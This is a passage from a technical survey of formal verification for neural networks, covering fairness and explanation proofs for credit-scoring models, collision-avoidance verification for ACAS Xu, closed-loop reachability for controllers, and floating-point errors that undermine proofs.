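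The flip test is also easy to pass. A network that doesn't receive gender as an input gets a perfect score because there is nothing to flip. The toy network from earlier, which has no gender input, approves an applicant when the debt ratio is at most the employment figure plus 0.1. Suppose every applicant has a debt ratio of 0.5, men's employment figures are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.8, and women's are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.6. The network approves all the men and half the women. Employment length here is a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about the protected one. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, name such correlations as one of the main difficulties in enforcing individual fairness, and the flip test does not detect them. A lender can look for the gap by comparing approval rates, which requires data on applicants but no proof.

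Closing the gap in approval rates can worsen the results of the flip test. Suppose the lender adds 0.2 to the employment figure of every applicant recorded as a woman. All the women now get the loan, so the approval rates match, but half of them would be refused if they were recorded as men. Before the change, recorded gender made no difference to any decision.

In *FairNNV*, Tumlin and colleagues retrained the three census networks with adversarial debiasing, in which a second network is trained to predict a person's gender from the first network's output and the first is penalised when the prediction is correct. Group fairness measures improved in all three. The ratio between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions improved by 0.05 to 0.15, while accuracy changed by less than 0.3 percentage points. Yet the debiased networks generally had lower verified fairness scores than the originals.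 Tumlin and colleagues suggest that debiasing worked on the observed data but not in sparsely populated regions nearby, which the verifier also covers. The toy example points to a simpler possible explanation. The verifier was able to flip gender, so the debiased networks must still have taken it as an input, and they could have used it to offset differences in the other features. If so, a lender has to choose which kind of equality it wants, because a verifier can check only the definition it is given.

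### Counterexamples anywhere in the domain

Fairify, a verifier by Biswas and Rajan, covers the whole input domain, whereas a sample of 100 records doesn't show how the network treats everyone else. It looks for any pair of inputs that differ only in the protected attribute and get different decisions. To keep the search manageable, it divides the domain into partitions, uses interval arithmetic to remove neurons that cannot affect the output in a given partition, and passes the reduced network to an SMT solver. According to Zhang and Sun, Biswas and Rajan tried it on 25 networks for three classification tasks. The verifier refuted fairness for 19, left 6 undecided and proved it for none.

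These results are less damning than they look, because a global fairness test has the same problem at the decision boundary as global robustness. If gender shifts the score by even 0.001 near the cut-off, some conceivable applicant gets a different decision as a man than as a woman. A single counterexample shows that gender can change a decision, but not how many people this affects.

Sampling inputs at random from the domain can overestimate or underestimate how often changing a protected attribute alters decisions for real people. Ma and colleagues found that changing gender altered the decision for 7.4% of random inputs on German Credit but only 2.6% of the recorded borrowers. On Adult Census, changing age altered the decision for 3.7% of random inputs but 21.6% of real records.

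Athavale and colleagues (2024) made the global test more useful by asking for equal treatment only where the network is confident. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, adapt their condition as follows. For all inputs x and x',

if x and x' are similar and conf(x) > κ, then D(x) = D(x').

Here conf(x) is the network's confidence in its decision on x, and κ is a threshold between 0 and 1. For fairness, "similar" means that the permitted features match to within a set tolerance while the protected ones differ. If the protected features must also match, the same formula expresses global robustness. This is a two-safety property, because a counterexample consists of two runs of the program, neither of which is wrong by itself. The threshold removes the difficulty at the cut-off because confidence is low there.

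Kresse's team applied the condition to networks made of logic gates such as AND and XOR instead of weighted sums. Each class has its own block of output gates, and confidence is the winning class's share of all the output gates that are on. If 18 gates are on for "good risk" and 6 for "bad risk", confidence is 0.75. Because every value in the network is true or false, a logic solver can analyse it exactly. The team searched for the lowest κ at which no unfair pair exists. Its German Credit example used a network with three layers of 50 gates each. Single queries took less than 10 seconds, and changing the recorded age never altered a decision at any confidence.

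The solver did not finish within eight hours on German Credit models with more than 100 gates per layer, even though the team had already reduced each numerical feature to five bands. For the other data sets, which have fewer features, it finished on all models with up to 300 gates per layer.

A lender could let the network decide when its confidence is above the threshold κ and send all other applicants to a loan officer. Whether this is practical depends on the share of the lender's own applicants who clear the threshold, which the lender would need to know. Kresse and colleagues confirmed that at least one possible input reaches the required confidence, which rules out the case where the theorem is true but applies to no input.

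### Networks made to pass

If trained networks keep failing, a developer can try to build the property in. Zhang and Sun start with tiny random weights, so that the network does almost nothing, and use Fairify to prove that this starting point is fair. For German Credit the proof took 2.3 minutes. During training they then randomly replace the protected attribute in some records. An attribute with k possible values keeps its true value with probability

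p = e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1),

where the developer chooses γ. With two values and γ = 0, p is one half, so the recorded gender is a coin toss and the network can learn nothing from it.

Zhang and Sun's central theorem is weaker than the guarantee of fairness they claim for the trained network. It shows that if certain gradients average out to zero, a network that was fair before an update is "expected" to be fair after it. A further bound limits the chance that an actual update differs from the average by more than a given amount, and this chance shrinks as the training sample grows. But a lender deploys a single trained network, not an average over many training runs, and even a small remaining effect of gender can change a decision at the cut-off. The lender would therefore still have to verify the finished network, which the method was meant to make unnecessary. Leaving gender out of the inputs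 would guarantee the same property.

Ma and colleagues instead repair a network after training. Their method takes 100 records and, for each, the set of people who count as similar. It computes bounds on the last hidden layer's outputs across each set and adjusts the earlier layers to narrow those bounds. A MILP solver then finds the smallest change to the final layer that provably gives everyone within each of the 100 sets the same decision.

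On German Credit, the repair was also effective outside the sets it covered. Before the repair, changing gender altered the decision for 26 of the 1,000 borrowers. Afterwards it altered none, and the team found no such case among 100,000 random inputs. The check on the borrowers is exact because it tries every recorded value of gender for each of them, but the random inputs are only a sample. Retraining the network on extra copies of the records with the gender flipped, a more obvious remedy, raised the number of affected borrowers from 26 to 43.

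The repair lowered the network's accuracy on 300 test borrowers from 72.67% to 69.67%, or from 218 correct answers to 209. The difference is small, but approving everyone would be right about 70% of the time, because 700 of the 1,000 people in German Credit are labelled good risks. Approving everyone would also pass any fairness check. Before calling the repair a success, a lender would want to know how many bad risks the repaired network still refuses.

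Monotonicity is easier to build in. If no path from the debt input to the score has a positive product of weights, the score can never rise with debt, because a ReLU never turns an increase into a decrease. The toy network's term + ReLU(x₁) breaks this rule. The rule also excludes some monotonic scores. For example, a network with one hidden layer that follows it cannot produce a score that is flat at low debt, falls in the middle and is flat again at high debt.

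In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) avoid the restriction by training an ordinary ReLU network with a penalty when its output moves in the wrong direction. They then use a MILP solver to check whether the network is monotonic everywhere. If it isn't, they increase the penalty and train again. The lender can use an ordinary network but must run the heavier search that a global monotonicity check requires. Unlike a fairness proof for 100 borrowers, the resulting certificate covers every applicant in the domain.

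### Exact explanations

Verifiers can also check the explanation of a decision. Many lenders explain a score with Shapley values, which divide the difference between an applicant's score and a typical score among the applicant's features. Let v(S) be the average output when the features in the set S come from the applicant and the rest come from a background group of other people. With n features, the value for feature i is

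φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. This is the average effect of switching feature i to the applicant's value, over all the orders in which one could switch the features. Twenty features have about a million subsets, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample of them.

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on SHAP values. It uses bound propagation to limit v(S) over a group of feature subsets at once, then splits the groups with the loosest limits into subsets that include a given feature and subsets that don't. The limits tighten until they meet at the exact value or are tight enough for the user.

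For a German Credit network with 20 features and 8 hidden neurons, the method took a median of 20 seconds per applicant to compute the exact values, while trying every subset took 9 seconds. On a larger problem, a credit-card default data set with 23 features and a network with three layers of 64 neurons, the method took 133 seconds, while trying every subset ran out of memory. These medians come from ten test records per data set. On three other data sets, with 28, 56 and 58 features, the method failed to produce tight bounds.

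Exact values still depend on the background group. In the toy network, an applicant at (0.6, 0.4) scores 0.8 and is refused. When the comparison is with someone at (0.2, 0.5), who scores 1.2, switching debt first lowers the score by 0.3 and switching it second lowers it by 0.4. Debt therefore accounts for the average, −0.35, and employment for the remaining −0.05. When the comparison is with someone at (0.5, 0.9), who scores 1.4, debt accounts for −0.1 and employment for −0.5. Both calculations are exact, but the main reason for the refusal is debt in the first and employment length in the second. Boetius and colleagues used 100 background records in their credit experiments. A lender who uses accepted applicants as the background may get different reasons from one who uses all applicants. Whether either set of reasons meets a lender's duty to explain a refusal is a legal question.

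The explanation also describes the network, not the borrower. The network for credit-card defaults was right on 90% of its training records but only 71% of its test records, so some of what it learned applied only to the training data. Exact Shapley values attribute the part of the score that comes from this overfitting as accurately as the rest.

### Which applicants count as close

Local robustness and individual fairness both need a distance between applicants, and credit data has no natural one. In German Credit, loans range from 250 to 18,424 marks and from 4 to 72 months, and borrowers are between 19 and 75 years old. If the developer scales each feature to run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.05 allows simultaneous changes of about 909 marks, 3.4 months and 2.8 years in either direction. These amounts depend on the largest and smallest values in the file, not on how borrowers differ or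 how clerks make mistakes. For one of their tests, Ma and colleagues set the limit in ordinary units, treating borrowers as similar when their loan amounts fall within an interval of 100 marks. The scaled distance allows an interval about eighteen times as wide, so two proofs of "fair treatment for similar borrowers" can use very different definitions of "similar".

Categorical features cannot change by a small amount. Software usually represents housing status as a row of zeros with a single one, in the position for "owner" or "tenant", so a box around that row includes impossible applicants, such as one who is 95% owner and 5% tenant. Tumlin and colleagues vary only the numerical features, while Kresse and colleagues add constraints that force every input to be a valid encoding and keep the permitted categories equal. Neither approach covers a clerk who selects the wrong category, but the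 lender can list the plausible mistakes and check each one separately.

Some features also have to agree with each other. If the loan amount and term stay the same, the monthly instalment can't fall by a tenth on its own, and an applicant's years of employment can't exceed their age. Ghamizi and colleagues (2020), in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, tested a major bank's real system for scoring overdraft requests. Standard attack methods produced many altered applications that fooled the model, but every one of them broke the rules of the domain and could not have occurred. The team then wrote a search that respected those rules, and it found thousands of valid applications that fooled the model. After they retrained the model on such examples, this attack failed. This was a test and not a proof, so a different search might still succeed.

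If a verifier proves a property for a box that includes impossible applicants, the property also holds for the possible ones. If it returns a counterexample, somebody has to check whether such an applicant could exist. A lender who leaves out the constraints that exclude impossible applicants will therefore see too many refutations but no false proofs. Simple constraints, such as total debt being at least as large as card debt, are easy to add to a MILP problem. A rule that multiplies two features, such as instalment times number of months, is harder to add. The lender can often avoid it by varying only the fields on the form and calculating the other features inside the function to be verified.

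The right region also depends on the claim, and a single ε for all features fits neither a claim about clerical errors nor one about applicants who game the system. For clerical errors, the region should include changes in both directions to any field that a person types. For applicants who game the system, it should include only changes to what they can misstate or rearrange, in the direction that helps them, and by as much as they could get away with. That amount may be far more than 0.05 for a self-reported income and zero for a default on file with a credit bureau.

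### What a thousand borrowers cannot show

German Credit appears in all five recent verification studies discussed here, which makes it the main public evidence on whether such proofs work for lending, but it is a weak basis for conclusions about a lender today. On a test set of 300, an accuracy of 69.67% has a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 5 percentage points, which is wider than most of the differences between competing methods. Even finding no affected borrowers among all 1,000, as happened after the repair, would be compatible with a rate as high as 3 in 1,000 in a larger population, so a bank with a million applicants a year could have 3,000 cases. Small groups, such as older women with short employment records, may have only a few members in the dataset.

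The borrowers are also a selected group. A lender observes repayment only for people who received a loan, so such data contains no outcomes for rejected applicants. A verifier can still prove that the network treats those applicants consistently, but the data cannot show whether its decisions about them are correct. One old sample also cannot show how well a model performs as the applicants change.

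The gender column in the German Credit data set is unreliable. Grömping (2019), in *South German Credit Data*, traced the records to loans made between 1973 and 1975 and found serious errors in the published code table. The data set combines sex and marital status in one variable, and a single code covers both single men and women who are not single, so sex can't be recovered from the file. When an experiment flips "gender" on German Credit, the verifier's proof holds for the column as coded, but that column marks some men as women.

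## Verification experiments on learned controllers

An early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid other traffic, is a common benchmark in research on controllers, as German Credit is in credit scoring. The designers worked out the best advice for every situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 GB. Certified avionics computers have little memory, so the designers also trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 MB. Researchers have tested verifiers on these networks, or simplified versions of them, since 2017.

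The system issues one of five advisories every second. "Clear of conflict" leaves the aircraft on its course, and the other four are turns to the left or right at 1.5° per second (weak) or 3° per second (strong). Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the two speeds. The previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft reach the same height determine which of the 45 networks runs. Failure means a near mid-air collision, which occurs when the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 ft apart horizontally.

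### Ten properties of the networks

Katz and colleagues used their verifier, Reluplex, to check ten properties of these networks. Some properties applied to one network and others to almost all 45, for a total of 171 checks. The verifier proved the property in 130 of them, refuted it in 36 and ran out of time in 5.

Of the 36 refutations, 35 concerned one property, which required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. The team later decided that this property was mistaken and that the networks' behaviour was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. The remaining refutation exposed a real error, an input for which a network's advice was inconsistent with the table.

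The verifier timed out on the only property that covered the full range of distances, directions and speeds. The proved properties cover much smaller regions. Four of them, each checked on a single network, apply only if the intruder's heading is within 0.6° of directly opposite the aircraft's own.

### Why true properties do not add up to collision avoidance

One proved property is that when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" never gets the best score, so the network always commands a turn. The property held for all 42 networks tested. It covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 ft, with speeds of at least 980 ft/s for the aircraft and 960 ft/s for the intruder, so the two meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn moves the aircraft only about 22 ft sideways in that time, so if the two are at the same height, a near mid-air collision is already unavoidable.

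Another proved property is that the network advises "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. The property covers distances from 250 to 400 ft. This network handles aircraft at the same height, for which every distance in that range already counts as a near mid-air collision.

Proving the same property over a larger region would not guarantee that the aircraft avoids the intruder. Suppose a network commanded some turn at every distance whenever an intruder was ahead. It could still command strong left, strong right, strong right and strong left in successive seconds, then repeat the sequence. The heading would swing 3° to one side, back, 3° to the other side and back. Every advisory would be a turn, as the property requires, but an aircraft flying at 1,000 ft/s would stay within about 52 ft of its original line, return to it every four seconds, and keep flying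 toward the intruder.

The gap is easy to see in symbols. Let xₖ be the state at second k, meaning the positions, headings and speeds of both aircraft, their vertical separation and the previous advisory. Let N(x) be the advisory that the networks give in state x, and let f describe how the aircraft move. Then

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, N(xₖ)).

An open-loop proof shows that N(x) is an acceptable advisory for every state x in a region R. Collision avoidance requires that no permitted starting state x₀ leads to a later state xₖ that is a near mid-air collision. The open-loop proof does not include the dynamics f, so it cannot rule out a series of acceptable advisories that brings the aircraft too close to the intruder. It also does not cover states outside R, many of which the aircraft must pass through before it gets near the intruder.

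### Collisions in the closed loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the motion of the two aircraft. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, that the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately, and that the intruder flies straight at constant speed. A real system would face harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

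The method works backwards from near mid-air collisions. It first divides them into small sets, 1,267,200 in total, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the previous advisory and whether the vertical separation is changing. For each set, it computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and runs the networks to find which of those states would have produced the advisory that leads to the collision. It then repeats the step from the states that remain. If it reaches a state at a distance of more than 60,760 ft, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path to a collision. If it runs out of states before reaching that distance, no such path exists.

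To keep the number of network runs finite, Bak and Tran round the state to a grid before passing it to the networks. A collision path in the rounded system may not exist in the original, so they replay each one without rounding. Within a minute, they usually found a path that led to a near mid-air collision in the original system.

In one of these encounters, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's line of flight when the system turns it back into the intruder's path. In another, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, and the angle representing its direction jumps from −180° to 180°. Bak and Tran think the jump is the likely cause. None of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked would have revealed either fault.

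The same method can also prove safety, but Bak and Tran managed this only for restricted speeds. They proved in about 32 minutes that the rounded system has no collision path when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. At 964 ft/s, they found a collision in the original system. The proven range starts at about 590 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise, so the proof would be of little use to most operators of unmanned aircraft.

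The proof also applies only to the rounded system, not to the original networks, and it checks positions only once a second. Two aircraft that meet head-on at these speeds can cross the 1,000 ft wide danger zone in less than half a second, so a near mid-air collision could happen between two checks. Bak and Tran note that standard techniques would extend the analysis to continuous time.

How much these collisions should worry regulators depends on how often they would happen. Bak and Tran also simulated random encounters across the whole operating range. About 1 encounter in 88,000 ended in a near mid-air collision when the aircraft were at the same height throughout, compared with about 1 in 21 million when they started at different heights. In 150 million simulations with changing heights, no collision involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 ft/s, although the backward search had found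 one at 964 ft/s.

Developers usually judge aircraft collision avoidance systems by comparing the number of near mid-air collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters. This comparison is reasonable because no system can prevent every collision, such as when a faster aircraft is trying to hit a slower one. But as Bak and Tran point out, a system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened. A regulator that wanted to rule out these collisions could ask for a narrower proof that the system never turns a safe encounter into a collision.

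### Storing the right answer wherever the network errs

Some of these collisions may come from errors that the networks made in copying the table. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) removed such errors at every point of a grid. They used two simplified open-source versions of the system, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They ran the trained networks at every grid point and, wherever the advice differed from the table's, stored the table's answer in a list of exceptions. In use, the system rounds the current state to the nearest grid point, looks for it in the list, and runs the network only if it isn't there.

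| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the networks were right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exception list | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point, even if the networks learned it poorly, because a worse network only makes the exception list longer. This exhaustive checking needs no verifier and works for any type of network. It directly addresses the problem of small verified regions, provided the grid represents the real domain well enough.

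The guarantee from Christensen and colleagues can rule out collisions only if three assumptions hold. First, rounding must not matter, although directions are 9° apart on average. If they are evenly spaced, rounding can shift the apparent position of an intruder 50,000 ft away by almost 4,000 ft. The original table-based system interpolates between grid points, so its advice there can differ from that of the version that rounds. Second, speeds must not matter, because the version that advises turns fixes both aircraft at 200 ft/s, while the standards for the real system cover speeds up to 600 knots. Third, the table must be right, because Christensen and colleagues treat it as the specification and their guarantee does not rule out a collision that the table's advice would cause.

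The networks may not be needed at this scale. The system only answers for grid points, so a table with one byte per point would do the same job. It would take about 2.1 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents, less than the networks and exception lists combined. Christensen and colleagues estimate that tighter storage would cut the larger system to about 20 MiB. Compression could matter much more for the full ACAS Xu, which would need about 1.2 billion grid points for each previous advisory and time step, but they warn against using these figures to predict the size of a production system.

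An earlier version of the idea covers the space between grid points. According to Christensen and colleagues, Damour's team divided the domain into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check whether the network's advice was consistent with the table throughout each box. Boxes that failed the check went on the exception list. The proof applies only to aircraft at the same height, each flying at one fixed speed.

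Neither version establishes collision avoidance by itself. Bak and Tran's backward search would suit such a system well, because it assumes that the state is rounded before it reaches the networks. When they fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 ft/s, they proved the rounded prototype safe in about a minute. The collisions appeared when the speeds could vary, and the simplified turn system cannot represent different speeds.

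### A tank that never overflows

Reachability analysis usually runs forwards instead, and its overestimates can grow with every step. A water tank in a process plant is simple enough to show by hand how this happens. Let h be the water level in metres. Each minute, the inflow raises the level by some amount d between 0.1 and 0.3, and a network opens a drain that lowers it by

u = ReLU(0.5h − 0.8).

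The next level is h + d − u. The level starts between 1.9 and 2.1 m, and the operator has to keep it between 1 and 3 m.

| Minute | Range from interval arithmetic (m) | True range (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.900–2.100 | 1.900–2.100 |
| 1 | 1.750–2.250 | 1.850–2.150 |
| 2 | 1.525–2.475 | 1.825–2.175 |
| 3 | 1.188–2.775 | 1.813–2.188 |
| 4 | 0.700–3.075 | 1.806–2.194 |

After four minutes, interval arithmetic can no longer rule out an overflow, although the true level stays within 20 cm of where it should be. As in the credit example, the calculation combines values that cannot occur together, here the highest level and the smallest drain opening. The error from each minute then carries into the next calculation and grows.

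A verifier that tracks the link between level and drain avoids the problem. While the ReLU is on, the next level is 0.5h + 0.8 + d. If h is between 1.8 and 2.2, the next level is at least 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.8 and at most 1.1 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 2.2. Checking this single step therefore proves that the level never leaves the range once it is inside. A set with this property is called an invariant.

The proof depends on the stated inflow. If a burst pipe raised the inflow to 0.8 m per minute, a tank at 2.2 m would exceed the 3 m limit after three minutes.

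### Proofs without a time limit

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, apply the idea of an invariant to vehicles and aircraft. They object that most closed-loop proofs cover only seconds of operation, whereas the safety of a cruise control must not depend on the length of the trip. In their method, an engineer first uses a logic for programs and differential equations to prove that a set of permitted actions, called a control envelope, keeps the machine safe forever. A verifier then checks that the network always chooses an action from the envelope.

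A simplified version of their cruise-control example shows how the two parts fit together. A car follows another that drives at constant speed. Let g be the gap in metres and v the speed at which the gap is closing, and let the brakes reduce v by up to 5 m/s each second. Stopping the approach takes v²/10 metres, so the car can still avoid a collision as long as

g > v²/10.

Once a second the network chooses an acceleration a. After that second the gap is g − v − a/2 and the closing speed is v + a. As long as the car is still closing in, the action is permitted if

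g − v − a/2 > (v + a)²/10.

With a gap of 21 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the network may hold the car's speed, because the gap one second later would be 11 m and the car needs 10 m to stop. It may not accelerate the car by 1 m/s², because the gap would then be 10.5 m and stopping would take 12.1 m. Full braking is always permitted, so the network always has a safe choice. If a verifier proves that the network's choice is permitted in every state where g > v²/10, where g is the gap in metres and v is the closing speed in m/s, the car never hits the one in front.

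This last step is an open-loop proof, like those of Katz and colleagues' ten properties. It is sufficient here because the envelope already accounts for the motion of the cars and the region includes every state the car can reach. Open-loop properties can therefore establish safety, but someone must derive them from the physics, not just list situations in which the right advice seems obvious.

The rule contains squared terms, and most verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues wrote a tool that divides the problem into linear pieces and uses exact reasoning where approximation is too coarse. They applied it to cruise control, steering and vertical collision avoidance. For collision avoidance, they proved some scenarios safe for unlimited time and mapped all the regions with counterexamples in others. An engineer could use the map to retrain the network or decide where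 a backup controller must take over.

The guarantee still depends on the assumptions built into the envelope, which in the example include that the car in front never brakes. To cover braking, a manufacturer would need an envelope with larger gaps and a network that stayed within it.

### How large a controller can be

Closed-loop reachability handles far smaller networks than open-loop verification, partly because every time step adds another copy of the network to the calculation. A controller with 100 neurons that runs for 200 steps becomes a chain with 20,000 neurons, with the equations of motion between the copies. Computing one step at a time instead makes the overestimates accumulate, as they did in the tank. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, put the limit at controllers with a few hundred neurons, while the planners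 they want to use, such as diffusion models, often have millions of parameters.

Nath and colleagues verify the planner's paths one at a time rather than the planner itself. They train one small network, with at most about 100 neurons, to follow whatever path the planner produces. For each path, reachability analysis then covers only this network, the robot's equations of motion and a bounded disturbance. If every reachable position is safe, the path goes into a library. In use, the robot follows verified paths that resemble what the planner would have done.

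The size of the planner no longer matters, because the proof doesn't depend on how the path was produced. But each proof covers one path from one set of starting positions, with obstacles where the analyst placed them. If an obstacle moves, the robot needs a path verified for the new layout.

### Controllers that see through a camera

Verifying a controller that steers from camera images requires a description of the images it might receive. A box around a single image, which lets each pixel vary within a fixed range, describes them poorly. A box large enough to include the same scene at night also includes countless images that no camera could produce, and a verifier will find failures among them.

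Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a short code (eight numbers in their driving example) and the other reconstructs the image from it. They collect the codes of images that call for a certain range of steering, such as a left turn, and draw a convex region around them. A verifier then checks, for the reconstruction network and the controller together, that every code in the region leads to steering in the right range. As with the image generator in the verification contest, the verifier has far fewer dimensions to search than if it searched over full images.

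Parameshwaran and Wang's proof covers only images that the reconstruction network can produce. They assume that the controller reacts almost identically to an image and its reconstruction, and they aim for a difference of about 1%. This difference can be measured on recorded images but not on those the car has yet to see. The method also assumes that any mixture of codes for left turns is a code for a left turn, which the shape of the region does not guarantee. Because they build the region from codes within two standard deviations of the average and enlarge it only slightly, it tends to leave out unusual images, which are the most likely to cause trouble.

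### Steering between the test conditions

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, compared a verifier's predictions with the behavior of a simulated car. They used two roads in the CARLA simulator, a highway loop and a 1.42-mile lap of an arterial road with tighter corners. A network steered the car using a single front camera while the car drove at a constant 20 mph. For each road, they trained one network on images from clear weather only and another on images from clear weather, fog, night and low sun. The four networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs.

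The team drove three laps for each network in each condition, and a lap failed if the car left its lane. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, so the centre of the car can be up to 0.668 m (2.19 ft) from the centre of the lane before the car leaves it.

To describe bad visibility, the team rendered the same view twice, once in clear conditions and once in, say, fog. Every image in between is a blend,

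x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_fog − x_clear),

where the strength s runs from 0 to 1. The verifier therefore has only one unknown for each view, however many pixels the image has. At each of 133 positions on the arterial road, it divided the range of s into 16 parts and computed limits on how far the steering could move from what the same network does in clear conditions.

The team then had to decide how much deviation is too much. If a car with speed v and wheelbase L holds a small steering error Δδ for a time T, it drifts sideways by

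y = v²T²Δδ / (2L).

With T = 1.85 seconds, the drift reaches 0.668 m at an error of about 0.84°, which corresponds to a relative bias of 1. The team averages the relative bias over the route and certifies a network for a condition if the average stays between −1 and 1 for every choice of strengths, even if the strength varies between positions.

On the highway, the verifier's result matched how the networks drove in all six cases with fog, night or low sun. The clear cases don't count because their deviation is zero by definition. However, the team chose the criterion on this road, after an earlier one based on the worst single image rejected networks that drove well. It also fitted T to the highway laps. The arterial road is a fairer test because the team applied the criterion there without changing anything.

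| Training | Condition | Laps on the arterial road | Furthest from lane centre | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | Fog | left the lane | over 2.19 ft | no |
| Clear only | Night | left the lane | over 2.19 ft | no |
| Clear only | Low sun | left the lane | over 2.19 ft | no |
| All four conditions | Fog | stayed in lane | 1.95 ft | no |
| All four conditions | Night | stayed in lane | 1.00 ft | no |
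| All four conditions | Low sun | stayed in lane | 2.19 ft | yes |

Both times the verifier rejected a network that drove safely, the rejection was correct. No single strength of fog or darkness pushed the average bias past the limit. But if the strength varies along the road so that it pushes the steering in the same direction at every position, the bias reaches 1.18 in fog and 1.21 at night. The team found the exact strengths that do this, so no sound verifier could have certified either case. Real fog varies along a road, but it is unlikely to have the worst-case strength at all 133 positions.

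Of the three cases in which the car stayed in its lane, the certified one had the smallest margin. The car strayed the full 2.19 ft allowed, to the precision reported. In the night case, which the verifier did not certify, it strayed at most 1.00 ft. A regulator could not use these certificates to judge which network drives more safely.

Ghalan and colleagues' main finding is that the network trained only on clear images failed between the test conditions. Under low sun, its relative bias was 0.37 at full strength, well within the limit, but 1.87 at strength 0.60. In fog, the bias rose from 0.69 at full strength to 1.01 at strength 0.41. A check at full strength alone would have certified the network in both cases.

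The laps do not support this explanation, because the team drove them at full strength. Under low sun, the car left its lane on every lap, although its average bias in that condition was only 0.37. The criterion therefore missed a failure that an ordinary test drive found, and the network failed verification only because its bias was larger at another strength. If the bias had stayed at or below 0.37 at every strength, the verifier could have certified the network despite this failure.

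Averaging over the route is one way this can happen. If the bias is 5 at ten neighbouring positions and zero at the other 123, the average is 0.38 and the network passes. But the positions are 1.6 seconds apart, so the car would have a steering error of five times the limit for about 16 seconds and would leave the lane almost at once. Left and right errors at different positions also cancel in the average.

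Another weakness is that the verifier has not analysed the images the camera sees once the car begins to drift and its view of the road changes. The constant T, the time an error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane, is supposed to account for this. The limit on steering depends on T², so a small change in T can change a verdict. If T were a tenth shorter, the worst fog and night cases of the network trained on all conditions would both fall within the limit. The highway verdicts are less sensitive and hold over a range of T whose longest value is 1.7 times its shortest.

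Ghalan and colleagues emphasise that ten strengths at each of 133 positions make 10¹³³ combinations, which nobody could drive or sample. But their criterion is an average with one term for each position, so the worst combination consists of the worst strength at each position. A tester can find it by running the network 1,330 times, without trying every combination. The verifier's advantage over this test is that it also covers the strengths between those ten.

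The team has not yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths where it predicts failure. It is also unclear how well a blend represents real conditions. Shadows move across the road as the sun goes down, whereas a 60% blend shows the whole scene partly darkened. The team had earlier rejected a realistic-looking mathematical model of fog because the network reacted to it much more strongly than to the simulator's own fog. The blends could have the same fault. A simple test would be to compare the network's steering on a blend with its steering on a rendered image of lighter fog.

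## Whether a proof holds for the software and machine in use

Proofs for credit models and controllers represent the network as a formula and the machine being controlled as a set of equations. But a lender runs compiled software on a particular processor, and a manufacturer fits physical sensors to a vehicle. If the system in use differs from the formula or equations, a correct proof may not apply to it.

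### How rounding can break a proof

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. They round the result of each operation, so the order of operations can change the answer. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and calculates 1,000 + 2 − 1,000. If it adds first, it gets 1,002, rounds this to 1,000, and ends with 0. If it subtracts first, it ends with 2. The same problem occurs in the common format with about 16 digits, where (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If an applicant's three debts are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 of income, a lender with a limit of 0.6 would refuse the applicant if it added the debts in the first order and approve the applicant if it used the second.

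A network layer may add up hundreds of terms, and software libraries add them in whatever order runs fastest on the hardware, which changes the rounding error. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested whether such differences can make a "proved" verdict false. They trained two small image classifiers to be robust and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on a MILP solver. They then ran each classifier with five standard routines that do the same calculation in different ways, two on an ordinary processor and three on a graphics processor. For each test image, they adjusted the brightness until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness, then searched the verified region for an image that the running software classified differently.

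They tried 32 images per classifier with each routine, 320 cases in all, and found a counterexample to a proved claim in 82. The fastest and least accurate of the graphics routines accounted for 32 of the 82.

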